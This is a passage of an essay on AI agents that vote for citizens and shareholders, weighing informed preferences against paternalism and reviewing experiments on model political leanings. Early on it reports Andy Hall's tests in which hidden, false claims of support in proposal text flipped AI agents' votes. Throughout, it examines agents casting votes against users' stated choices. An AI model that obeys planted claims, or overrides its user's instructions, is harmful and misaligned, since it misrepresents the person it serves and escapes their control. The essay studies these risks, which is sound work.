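The instructions used to carry out these choices can matter as much as the choices themselves. Andy Hall, who ran the Stanford class, tested this with company votes and describes the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. Investment funds vote on thousands of shareholder proposals each year, and many follow the recommendations of two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. JPMorgan was reportedly replacing these advisers with its own AI system, and Hall built a rough equivalent of that system.

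He wrote ISS's principles into the instructions of Claude Sonnet 4. The principles included board accountability, shareholder rights, pay that reflects performance, and openness about environmental and social risks. He then gave the model 35 real proposals and compared its recommendations with ISS's. With the right instructions, the recommendations matched on more than 90% of the proposals, or at least 32.

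But the agreement rate shifted noticeably when Hall made small changes to the wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" rather than "stakeholder accountability". Many people would consider both reasonable summaries of good corporate governance. Hall concluded that delegating to an AI doesn't remove ideology, because much of it moves into the prompt. He also seems to have searched for the right prompt using the same 35 proposals he used to measure agreement, so the 90% figure is probably somewhat too high.

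When building an ISS imitator, Hall could compare the output of each version of the prompt with what ISS had actually recommended, and keep the version that matched best. There is no record of how a fully informed Ana voted, so if two fair-sounding instructions produced different votes for her, the builder would have no similar way to tell which was right.

Hall also changed the proposals. ISS had opposed one that asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity programmes, and so did the imitator. When Hall added a section claiming that major asset managers supported the idea, the imitator switched to support it. A separate agent that he had built on Claude Opus 4.5 to follow his own views recommended voting against a human-rights report at Microsoft. It changed its recommendation after he added false claims about who supported the proposal, in text invisible to human readers. These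 models are now old, and a few successful attacks don't show how often such attacks succeed. Still, an agent gets facts from the text of a measure, and one side usually writes that text, so the agent shouldn't treat everything in it as information. Hall recommends training agents to ignore claims about who supports a proposal and concentrate on what it would require.

The ISS imitator resisted most of his other reframings, while a model without ISS's principles was quite easy to persuade. This is limited but useful evidence that a detailed definition makes an agent harder to manipulate, as well as easier to criticise.

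### Who should write the definition?

Ana has the best claim to decide which of her values count and how far down the table her agent may go. She is less well placed to choose the facts, because she doesn't know what she is missing. If she picked only sources she already agreed with, her "informed" vote would mostly repeat her current one. Her informed self might choose better sources, but the agent can't work out what that self would choose without first defining "informed." Yudkowsky conceded a similar circularity in his own proposal, where programmers would have to choose the first method for extrapolating humanity's volition, even if the extrapolated volition could later improve that method.

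Most citizens probably wouldn't choose any settings, just as very few investors used Vanguard's menu of voting policies. Whoever writes the defaults will therefore decide for nearly everyone, and unless someone intervenes, that will be the provider. Providers can test many versions and fix faults quickly. But they may have a stake in the result, their models have political leanings, and one mistake can affect every agent they run. If 54% of a city's agents would vote yes on a measure, and a slightly different prompt switches 5% of all the agents from yes to no, the measure fails with 49%. Hall imagines a future in which three systems control 80% of shareholder votes, and campaigners study those systems instead of persuading investors.

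An independent expert body would know more about housing supply than Ana or the provider, and it could estimate the probabilities in the rent example. But it might become a target, as the proxy advisers have. Hall cites research suggesting that a recommendation from ISS may swing a company vote by 20 percentage points. Critics accuse both firms of ideological bias, and Florida's attorney general has sued them. A body that defined "informed" for a whole electorate would have more influence and attract more pressure. Experts also have no special standing to decide how Ana should weigh current tenants against future ones.

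Citizens' panels seem better suited to judging whether a briefing is relevant and fair. Investor assemblies could do this for shareholder agents, and deliberative polls already include a similar check. But Fulay and colleagues warn that such assemblies are expensive, that powerful interests could capture them, and that the people who agree to take part may be unrepresentative. A panel also couldn't study every measure. California had ten statewide propositions on its ballot in November 2024, besides many local questions. A panel could instead set general rules and examine a sample of the briefings.

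Legislators have roughly defined "informed" for voters. California's official guide to that election had 128 pages of arguments, rebuttals and cost estimates, and the law requires it to include the opposing case. An agent could predict how Ana would vote if she had read the guide. This definition is modest and open to inspection. But campaigners on both sides contribute arguments, and Hall expects them to start writing for AI readers. The government may also want a particular result when a measure concerns its own taxes or powers. For company votes, Fulay and colleagues say legal duties remain uncertain because legislators designed financial rules for human decision-makers.

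Dividing the work would make sense. Ana would set the values and the distance, experts would supply the estimates, and a panel with members from both sides would approve the factual briefing. The law would require providers to publish their instructions and show how often a fair rewording changes the votes. Ana could then see which fact had changed her vote and who had vouched for it. This would be slower and more expensive than leaving everything to the provider, so it may be worth doing only for measures that many agents will vote on. It also leaves open whether Ana's agreement to the scheme would entitle the agent to vote against her stated view.

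## Would voting a citizen's informed preference be paternalistic?

Suppose Ana told her agent that she supports a rent cap, and it voted no because it correctly predicted that the evidence on housing supply would change her mind. If she finds out, she may well complain that it treated her like a child. Whether her complaint is fair depends partly on what she agreed to when she set the agent up and whether it could have asked her before voting.

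### Soft and hard paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent and is done only because the actor believes it will improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

The third condition is the doubtful one for Ana's agent. The agent voted no because she wants lower rents, so it was promoting her values, which is enough under this definition. But it wasn't trying to make her better off, and the no vote might even be bad for her if she had a flat she meant to keep. On a narrower definition, where paternalism means overriding someone for their own good, only an agent that voted for her best interests would clearly be paternalistic.

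The entry also distinguishes soft paternalism, which responds to ignorance or incapacity, from hard paternalism, which can override a choice that someone understands. It illustrates the difference with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. He speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knows.

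The four targets fare differently when Ana learns the facts:

| Target | Ana says yes without knowing the evidence | Ana knows the evidence and still says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Current preference | The agent votes yes, so it overrides nothing | The agent votes yes |
| Informed preference | The agent votes no, which is at most soft paternalism | The agent votes yes, because this is now her informed preference |
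| Reflective preference | The agent may vote against values she still holds, and her ignorance of the facts can't justify that | Overriding her is hard paternalism, unless something else impairs her choice |
| Best interests | The agent votes no, which is soft only if she doesn't know how the cap would affect her | The agent still votes no if the cap is bad for her, which is hard paternalism |

An agent that votes only on a citizen's informed preferences can't be a hard paternalist, as long as it accepts her answer once she has seen the evidence.

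Soft paternalism gives less support to voting Ana's informed preference than it seems to. Mill's bystanders may seize the man because they have no time to warn him, but Ana's agent usually has weeks. Mill also limited the example to certain danger, and thought that where there is only a risk, the person himself has to judge whether to take it (quoted in Ben-Moshe, 2023, *Internal and External Paternalism*). A forecast 70% chance that the rent cap will backfire is a risk. A soft paternalist should therefore want the agent to send Ana the forecast, and would have trouble defending an agent that changed her ballot.

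### Overruling people by their own standards

Reflective preferences are harder, because the agent may be overruling what Ana cares about as well as what she believes. Ben-Moshe discusses a partly fictional patient, Mr. R., who has been paralysed from the neck down in a riding accident. A few days later, he asks for his ventilator to be disconnected. He understands his condition and is competent to decide. But two years earlier, he had told his wife that no physical condition would make him prefer death. An intern wants to refuse his request because the trauma seems to have separated him from the values he has long lived by.

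Ben-Moshe calls this "internal" paternalism because the standard for overruling Mr. R. comes from Mr. R. himself. The standard could be his long-held values, or the ones he would hold if he thought about his situation more coherently. A doctor who gave blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society considers the patient's religion mistaken would be an "external" paternalist. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, especially if the patient could come to accept the standard by thinking it through. If Mr. R. still wants to die after discussing his situation over an extended period, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

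Under this classification, an agent is an internal paternalist if it votes according to Ana's reflective preference, and an external paternalist if it votes according to someone else's idea of her best interests. An agent that only corrects her factual beliefs is the mildest case, since it accepts her current values.

However, the intern's proposal can be reversed, unlike a vote. While the ventilator stays on, Mr. R. can think again and repeat his request next week. Once the agent has voted the way Ana would after reflection, she can't take the vote back, and she still hasn't done the reflecting. The closest equivalent to keeping the ventilator on would be to leave the measure blank on her ballot, but then she loses her vote on it.

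### Berlin on the "real" self

Isaiah Berlin thought that rulers had done great harm by claiming to know what people really want. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) distinguishes negative liberty, which is freedom from other people's interference, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The idea of being one's own master starts out harmless, but it suggests a person with two selves, a rational one that should be in charge and an unruly one that should obey. Other people can then claim to know what the rational self wants. Eventually they may identify that self with a church, a nation or a state, and force people to obey in the name of their own freedom.

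Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He reserved the phrase "monstrous impersonation" for the further claim that their real self has already chosen this goal, so nobody is coercing them. A ruler who believes this can ignore anything they say.

A voting agent makes the claim that Berlin attacked if Ana says yes and it votes no, then records the no as what she truly wanted. If it instead tells her that it voted against her stated preference and explains why, it admits to an override that she can dispute. The comparison with tyrants is a stretch for software that she can switch off, but Berlin's warning about protests applies directly. Suppose Ana read the evidence and still wanted to vote yes. If the agent answered that she couldn't really have understood it, its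 prediction would be impossible to refute.

Berlin also insisted that giving up liberty for justice or equality is still a loss of liberty, even when the exchange is worth it. Similarly, if informed votes led to better housing policy, that would be a benefit to weigh against Ana's loss of control over her ballot, but it wouldn't give her more control.

### Are informed preferences the real ones?

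Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, comes close to the view that Berlin feared. He proposes that everyone should vote, and that a statistical model should then estimate what the public would have wanted if it had been informed. Interviewers would ask each voter about their political preferences and background and give them a short quiz on politics. As in Bartels's method, the model would recalculate everyone's vote as if they were fully informed, here meaning that they answered every question correctly. In a British survey, this raises support for staying in the European Union from 49.4% to 54.5%. Ahlstrom-Vij argues that this is still rule by the people, because people's real preferences are their informed ones.

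Ahlstrom-Vij defends this claim with an argument from regret. In his example, someone backs a policy that cuts immigration only because she thinks it will help the economy, then learns that it would harm the economy. If asked whether she really wanted the policy, she would say no. She would also be more troubled by her own support for it than by a stranger's. He thinks this is because she let herself down by acting against what she actually preferred.

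But people also regret things just because they were responsible for them. A woman who becomes a vegetarian at forty may regret her own past dinners more than her neighbours' dinners. She still wanted her dinners at the time, so regret can't show which preference was real. The immigration example does show that the voter's choice didn't serve the goal she had in mind, which is a good reason to tell her before she votes.

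The model also represents individuals poorly. If someone answered every quiz question correctly and voted to leave the European Union, the model would still replace her vote with a probability based on people like her, so she might count as 55% in favour of staying. Her actual vote would only help to fit the model, along with everyone else's. A personal voting agent can do better because it can start from her own reasons.

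### An equal say

Ahlstrom-Vij argues that correcting votes need not be paternalistic, because votes affect other people. Objections to paternalism are strongest in cases like seat belts, where the person choosing bears most of the risk. Ana's vote on the rent cap affects what everyone in the city pays. Someone who corrects it to protect other tenants isn't acting for Ana's good, so the correction isn't paternalistic. He adds that nobody should use a model to correct people's choice of spouse or career, because the person choosing bears most of the risk there too.

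This is a good reply to the charge of paternalism, but Ana can still object. An election gives each citizen an equal say. If her neighbours' ballots count as they marked them and a company changes hers, she has lost her equal say, even if the company changed it only to help other tenants.

A system that corrected everyone's vote by the same rule would also overrule some groups more often than others. Althaus's estimates imply larger corrections for poor people than for rich people, and Ahlstrom-Vij reports that corrections are also larger for rural people and high school dropouts. Supporters of the system could reply that these groups would also gain the most, since their votes would serve their goals better. That may be true, but many people in these groups have good reason to be suspicious when someone better educated offers to vote for them.

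The philosopher Jason Brennan, who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016), thinks voters owe one another more care than they take. His competence principle, as Ahlstrom-Vij summarises it, protects citizens from having incompetent and morally unreasonable people make important decisions for them. In a newspaper article, Brennan (2016) blames voters' ignorance on incentives. If a philanthropist offered someone $10 million to pass an introductory economics course, they would probably study. They wouldn't bother for a one in 100 million chance of the same prize, which is worth ten cents, and a single vote is about as unlikely to matter.

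Brennan wants to consider "epistocracy", in which political knowledge carries more weight. One version is government by "simulated oracle", which works much like Ahlstrom-Vij's proposal, including the test of political knowledge. The government could then carry out the policies that a better-informed public would support. Brennan thinks this avoids giving extra power to groups that already know more about politics. The blog 200-Proof Liberals (2020) adds that officials could publish the raw votes for newspapers and political scientists to check the calculation.

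If Brennan is right that voters owe it to others to vote carefully, Ana has a reason to choose an informed agent, since a careless yes could raise other people's rents. But this duty depends on a particular view of what a vote is for. Michele Giavazzi has argued that citizens' accountability to one another can justify knowledge requirements for voting. *Second‐Order Political Equality and the Limits of Civic Accountability* (2026) replies that his argument favours one conception of voting over other reasonable ones. Ana might vote yes to show solidarity with tenants, whatever happens to rents. Evidence about housing supply would then give her no reason to change her vote, and an agent that assumed it did would misunderstand why she votes yes.

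### What makes the agent boss?

Even if Ana has a duty to vote carefully, it doesn't follow that someone else may vote for her. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people have authority because they know better. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patients' consent.

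Most citizens have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for political authority. His test is that the justification for that authority must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are. They might suspect, for example, that educated voters share a bias nobody has measured. Democracy can pass this test because it makes better decisions than a coin toss, and people can accept that without agreeing on who knows best.

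The economist Bryan Caplan objected in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do so without superior knowledge. In his view, a panel of economists that blocked a tariff would be stopping the majority from bossing consumers. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that some bosses can be legitimate, but that he was asking what makes them so, and greater knowledge isn't enough.

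Brennan has a different reply, which Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He argues that ignorance or incompetence can justify denying people power over others, not that knowledge entitles anyone to power. This avoids the fallacy, but it doesn't justify the simulated oracle. If Ana's ignorance disqualifies her yes vote, the obvious remedy is not to count it. Changing it to a no gives a statistical model, and whoever designed it, some power over her neighbours, which needs a separate justification.

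Ahlstrom-Vij responds to the worry about hidden bias by arguing that any electoral system might contain some unknown distortion, so if that possibility were enough to reject his proposal, it would rule out every election. This is a fair reply to a merely possible bias, but the doubts about language models are more specific, because Fulay and colleagues, among others, have measured the models' political leanings.

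Estlund's example of the doctor suggests that a personal voting agent could avoid paternalism in a way that a government couldn't. A simulated oracle's decisions would apply to everyone, including people who reject it, but Ana can decide for herself whether to use an agent that follows her informed preferences.

### "As judged by themselves"

Behavioural economists have looked for a way to help people without imposing other people's goals on them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed "nudges", which change how options appear without removing any of them or making them much more expensive. A cafeteria can put fruit at eye level, and an employer can enrol its staff in a pension scheme they are free to leave. The aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

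Some voting agents would meet this standard. An agent could nudge Ana by filling in her ballot with a no, showing her the evidence, and letting her change the vote before the ballot is sent. If it sent the no without telling her, it would have removed her option to vote yes.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, question whether people always have a judgment of the required kind. On their account, behavioural economists imagine a rational agent inside each person, assume that psychological errors distort this agent's consistent preferences, and try to "purify" people's choices by removing the errors. But psychology provides little reason to believe in this inner agent. Someone might want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She needn't have made a mistake in reasoning, so she couldn't necessarily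 work out which she truly prefers by reasoning perfectly.

The same could be true of Ana and the water bonds. If she favours refinancing after a question about her bills and opposes it after a question about the city's debts, she may have no underlying preference for the agent to find. The criticism applies less to an informed vote against the rent cap. Ana has a stated goal and a false belief about how to achieve it, and the agent can correct that belief without assuming that her underlying preferences are complete and consistent. But it would have to assume that she would still care most about lower rents after reading the evidence, which it can only guess unless it asks her.

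### Can Ana agree in advance?

Voting a citizen's informed preference shouldn't count as paternalistic if she consented to it, since paternalism by definition happens without consent. If Ana chose an informed-preference agent in January, understanding what it does, then she asked for its "no" vote in October. Similarly, a diner who can't read the menu may ask a friend to order for her, and she can't complain of paternalism if she gets a dish she wouldn't have picked.

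The difficulty comes when Ana sees the October ballot and tells the agent to vote yes. Ben-Moshe mentions a similar dispute about advance directives, in which people record how they want doctors to treat them if they lose the capacity to decide. Some philosophers would follow the earlier instructions even when a patient with dementia now resists them, and others would give priority to the patient's present interests. Another proposal is to look for a further preference about how to resolve such conflicts. When Ana sets up the agent, it could ask what it should do if she later gives an instruction that seems to rest on a mistake.

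If she hasn't answered that question, the agent should follow her latest instruction. A patient who writes a directive expects to become less competent, but Ana in October is as competent as she was in January and has now seen the measure. She should therefore be able to overrule a single vote at any time before the agent casts it, without giving up the agent. Some people might reasonably want some protection against hasty changes. If Ana knows that last-minute advertising sways her, she could ask the agent to wait a day before accepting a change.

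Ana also has to know when the agent disagrees with her. Fulay and colleagues argue that users should be told explicitly if an AI representative will exercise its own judgment. A sentence in the terms of service wouldn't help Ana much, because the rent cap wasn't on the ballot when she accepted them. The agent should warn her about each vote it intends to change. If informed votes differ from current ones about one time in ten, as Bartels's estimates suggest for presidential elections, she would get about five warnings in fifty votes. An agent that changes votes silently is very hard to defend when warning her would be such a small burden.

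Ana's silence after a warning would be weak evidence of consent, because she may not have opened the message. People also tend to stay with the default, which is largely why automatic enrolment in pensions raises savings. If she has already told the agent how she wants to vote, it would be safer to follow that instruction unless she approves the change.

Consent also requires Ana to understand what she is choosing, though she doesn't need to understand housing economics. In discussing who should set his test of political knowledge, Brennan makes the related point that voters may be able to say what makes a good voter even if they can't answer hard questions about trade. Ana may likewise be able to choose a source she trusts on housing. But she has to know who selects the facts, how often the agent misjudges her preferences, and whether an "informed" vote follows her own goals or someone else's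 idea of her interests. A company could check her understanding by showing her a few past measures on which the agent would have voted against her stated view and asking whether she would have wanted it to.

Surveys of what people want from an agent would need similar examples. The Dutch voters who wanted politicians to follow citizens' views were asked about politicians, and the question didn't separate citizens' current views from their informed ones. Fulay and colleagues leave for future research whether people would endorse an AI trustee once they knew the trade-offs. The survey's wording would probably matter a lot. Many people might like an agent that votes as they would if they had read everything, but dislike one that sometimes votes against what they told it, even though both descriptions fit the same agent.

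Even valid consent covers only the person who gives it. Democracies generally forbid people to sell their votes, even when buyer and seller both agree, because everyone else has a stake in the election. Fulay and colleagues warn that a widespread shift towards AI trustees could concentrate power among model providers. Ana's neighbours could object to this concentration of power even if every user had consented.

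### What doctors ask a patient's family

When a patient can't speak for themselves and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a relative, what the patient would have chosen. They turn to the patient's best interests only if nobody can tell. Writing on AI trustees often combines these two questions of what a person would choose and what is best for them. The surrogate also hears the diagnosis and the likely results of treatment, which the patient may never have known, so doctors are asking for something close to the patient's informed preference.

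Surrogates often mispredict what patients want. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their surrogates predicted those answers correctly 68% of the time. The surrogates did no better when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. The agents in the Stanford class matched 62% of their students' votes. The tasks are too different to compare the rates directly, but evidently even people who know each other well find this kind of prediction difficult.

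Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", a language model fine-tuned on material about one patient, such as their own writing and records of their past decisions. Earlier proposals relied on demographic data, and critics objected that this treated the patient as an average of similar people. Using personal data partly addresses that objection, but emails that someone wrote in good health may be poor evidence of what they would want on a ventilator. Relatives might also defer to the software when they should question it, and even a correct prediction isn't a decision that the patient made.

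The strongest reason for accepting these imperfect predictions is that somebody has to decide about the ventilator and the patient can't. If a doctor ignored a conscious, competent patient and asked her husband what she would want, she would be right to be angry even if he answered correctly. Ana is usually in the competent patient's position, because the agent can send her a message. If she were unconscious on election day, nobody would expect her husband to vote in her place, and missing one vote would harm her far less than the wrong medical treatment.

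Predictions are easier to justify when there are too many votes to ask about. Investment funds vote on thousands of shareholder proposals a year, and an investor couldn't answer a message about each one. She is competent but unavailable, which makes her a little more like the patient. With her permission, her agent could predict most of the votes and ask her only about the few where its prediction is least certain or contradicts something she has said.

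## What happens when a language model votes for people's long-term interests?

Doctors decide by a patient's best interests only as a last resort, but in *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues tested agents that start there. They compared these agents' votes with the same models' predictions of how people would vote. Voting for best interests brought most of the models closer to the expert position on policies where experts agree, but shifted votes towards the models' default positions where experts disagree.

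### One hundred invented voters

The voters in the experiment were fictional. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote biographies of 100 Americans, of whom 39 were Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. The biographies are detailed. Carlos Ramirez, for example, is a 29-year-old manager in San Diego who lives with his younger brother and plays in a local soccer league.

The policies covered fifteen topics. Ten were contested, including immigration, abortion, the minimum wage and universal healthcare. Experts have long agreed on the other five, which were childhood vaccination, fluoride in water, genetically modified food, free trade and carbon emissions. Each policy came in two versions with opposite meanings, which helps to detect a model that approves every policy.

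Fulay and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and a smaller model from each family, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku. They first asked each model whether the policy would benefit society as a whole, and treated the answer as its default stance. As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote. As a trustee, it scored how good a yes vote and a no vote would each be for the person, from 0 to 100.

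They combined the trustee's scores in two ways. In one method, the model gives a score for each five-year period over the next thirty years, and the total for each option is

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

Here u₀ is the score for the first five years and u₅ the score for the last five. If α is 0, only the first five years count, and if α is 1, all thirty years count equally. In the other method, the model gives just one short-term and one long-term score:

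U(α) = α · u(short) + (1 − α) · u(long)

In both methods, the trustee votes yes if the total for yes is higher. But raising α gives the future more weight in the first formula and less in the second. Fulay and colleagues average the two methods and treat α = 1 as the long-term end of the scale, so they presumably reversed the second scale before averaging, though they don't mention doing so.

The choice of α can change the vote. Suppose Ana had a flat that she meant to keep for ten years. A model might score a yes on the rent cap at 70, 60, 50, 40, 35 and 30 over the six periods, because the cap would help her until she had to move, and score a no at 50 throughout. Yes wins if α is below about 0.9, and no wins if it is higher. Discounting the future by 3% a year gives an α of 0.86 and a yes vote, while discounting it by 1% a year gives an α of 0.95 and a no vote. Economists disagree about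 rates in this range for public projects, so a designer could reasonably pick either.

### Maria and universal healthcare

One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who manages an arts organisation and cares for her elderly parents. Acting as a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare because of her politics and her business background. As a trustee, it gave these scores:

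| Maria's vote | Short-term benefit | Long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 55 | 70 |
| No | 75 | 50 |

If w is the weight on the short term, the totals are

yes: 55w + 70(1 − w) = 70 − 15w

no: 75w + 50(1 − w) = 50 + 25w

Both equal 62.5 when w is one half. Maria's agent votes no if the short-term weight is above one half and yes if it is below. Changing the weight can flip her vote even if nothing about her changes, so whoever sets the weight decides how she votes.

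The scores also mix Maria's welfare with her opinions. Claude's reasons for scoring a "no" vote as it did include that the vote fits her Republican values and that it avoids the disruption of changing systems. If her values raised the short-term score, then a designer who puts more weight on the long term also gives her opinions less influence.

Another voter, Margaret, is a Republican in poor health who supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65, because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote at 85 for the short term and 90 for the long term, and a no vote at 50 and 40. Yes scored higher on both, so the trustee would vote yes, against her predicted preference, however the short and long term were weighted.

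Neither result shows what these women would choose if they were better informed. To estimate Margaret's informed preference, a model would have to predict whether someone who values self-reliance would support the pension after learning what it would pay and what it would cost in taxes. She may already know that she would gain from the pension and oppose it anyway. The experiment had no condition in which a model made this prediction, so its results are evidence only about best-interests agents.

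### Closer to the experts, and to the models' own opinions

On the contested topics, every model's votes moved towards its default stance when it voted for people's long-term interests:

| Model | Votes matching its default as a delegate | Votes matching its default as a long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

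Averaged across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. All four models favoured more immigration by default.

On the topics where experts agree, three of the four models moved closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for instance, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as the main benefit of a trustee. But the models' default stances already matched the experts in 39 of 40 cases. (The exception was Claude Sonnet, which opposed a statement that genetically modified food should be allowed because it is safe.) A move towards the experts was therefore almost always a move towards the model's default too, so the experiment can't show whether the models were weighing evidence or repeating their default stances. Testing this would require topics on which a model's default is wrong.

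As a trustee, GPT-4o mini moved away from the experts because it tended to vote yes on both a policy and its opposite. It voted to ban genetically modified food on behalf of 97% of the voters and to allow it on behalf of all of them. It also voted both to raise tariffs and to keep them low. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough to produce reliable scores. The same problem probably explains some of its shift on contested topics, since its defaults on the original wordings were mostly yes.

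This explanation doesn't work for GPT-4o. On the reversed wordings, its default was usually "no", and its trustee votes mostly moved towards "no". For example, opposition to limiting immigration rose from 70% to 93%.

### Whose votes changed?

The shift on contested topics was very uneven:

| Voters | Votes matching the default as a delegate | Votes matching the default as a long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
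| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Republicans account for the entire rise in the overall average. They made up 36 of the 100 voters, so their 43-point rise adds about 15 points, while independents add less than one point and Democrats subtract about two. The gap between the parties also fell from 73 points to 24, so these agents would disagree much less than the people they were supposed to represent.

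Some of this may be what a good trustee should do. Several of the contested policies provide money or services, such as pensions, healthcare and housing, and people on low incomes would gain most from them. An accurate estimate of personal benefit should produce more yes votes for those people, whatever the model's political leaning. Real Republicans also changed their minds more than Democrats did during the deliberative poll in Dallas, so a larger Republican shift isn't proof of bias.

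The votes on meat are harder to defend. Three of the four models voted on behalf of almost every voter for people to eat less meat to reduce the impact on the environment. That may be good for society, but it is hard to believe that it serves the personal interests of all 100 people, with their different jobs and habits. Since the default question was about society and the trustee question was about one person, such similar answers suggest that the models sometimes didn't separate the two.

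The size of the shift also depends on the invented biographies. The 19% for Republicans is a model's prediction of how Republicans would vote, based on biographies that another model generated, and real Republicans probably vary more. If the delegate votes were too stereotyped, the shift away from them would look larger than it should. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check either the predicted votes or the estimated benefits against real people.

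Newer models have replaced all four, and nobody appears to have published a replication on them. On contested topics, each company's larger model showed a bigger gap between delegate and trustee votes than its smaller one (15 points versus 13 for Claude, and 20 versus 10 for GPT). Today's models might show even bigger gaps, but two pairs of old models are weak evidence for that.

### Where newer models stand by default

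Most leading models are still left of centre on political questionnaires, according to the research that *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises. The evidence on Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI makes, is mixed. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that this was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

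A model's answers to a political questionnaire may be a poor guide to how it would vote on a real measure. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire of 75 policy questions and compared their answers with those of members of parliament. As in earlier research, the models mostly agreed more with the left than with the right. He then gave nine leading models official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums. One refused to answer on almost all of them. The other eight mostly agreed with parties of the centre and centre-right, and a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict how it voted.

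Two models rejected most of the 48 proposals. Grok supported 3 and a model from the French company Mistral supported 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal spells out its costs. Left-wing parties tend to propose more changes, so this caution looks like a move to the right. Fulay and colleagues used single-sentence policies, which are closer to the questionnaire than to the referendums. An AI trustee might therefore lean less to the left on a real ballot and favour the status quo more.

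Memory could explain some of these votes, because the models may have read about the results during training. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision in 98% of the referendums. Agreement with the public didn't drop significantly for referendums held after a model's release, but there were very few of those. Memory is less likely to explain the differences between languages. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four Swiss languages on 98% of the votes, while Mistral's model did so on only half.

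Leading models also answered the questionnaire similarly. Average agreement between models from different families was 92%, compared with 89% between politicians of the same party. A citizen who dislikes one agent's politics may therefore find the other agents' politics similar.

A newer test comes closer to the question an AI trustee has to answer. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked chatbots to judge how 40 actions by American presidents would affect the country's flourishing over fifty years. He used models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and repeated the questions twice a day for thirty days before the November 2026 midterm elections. On a scale from −5 to +5, the average scores were +2.65 for Obama's actions, +2.04 for Biden's, −0.67 for Trump's in his first term and −2.95 for Trump's in his second. Two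 different chatbots asked on the same day disagreed about whether an action was good or bad only about 4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the judgments are consistent, but it doesn't show that they are right. The chatbots may have agreed because the evidence is clear or because they share a political leaning, and nobody can yet check an action's effects after fifty years. Claude also helped select the actions.

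Vasilyev also found three changes in the services that altered the judgments but that users could see little or no sign of. For example, Claude Opus 5's answers became markedly more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released a successor. If personal voting agents ran on such a service, the date they filled in their ballots could affect the result.

Some models avoid taking sides when they can. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), six models wrote about 107 issues in the Swedish election. GPT usually wrote balanced text on 77 of them, while Grok usually supported the proposition on 50. The propositions pointed in different political directions, so this doesn't show that Grok leans left or right. A ballot has no option for a balanced answer, so a model that is neutral in conversation still needs a way to choose when it votes, unless it abstains.

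### If millions of people used the same model

Fulay and colleagues worry about what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which many people's decisions depend on one system. The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, helps to explain the danger. It concerns votes between two options, one of which is correct. If n voters (an odd number) decide independently and each is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

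P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k runs from the smallest majority, (n + 1)/2, up to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. When p is above one half, this chance grows with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

Suppose each voter is right 55% of the time. A majority of 101 voters is then right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9% of the time, because the voters make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out. If one model that was right 55% of the time cast all the votes, they would all share the same mistakes, and the majority would be right only 55% of the time, no matter how many votes it cast.

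A good model would presumably be right more often than that. If it were right 90% of the time, 101 people who copied it would do better than 101 independent voters, though 1,001 independent voters would still beat them. If a common misconception meant each voter was right only 45% of the time, the majority of 101 would be right about 16% of the time, and an accurate model could then help a lot. Real voters also share newspapers, parties and mistakes, so comparing an imperfect model with the theorem's perfectly independent voters would be unfair.

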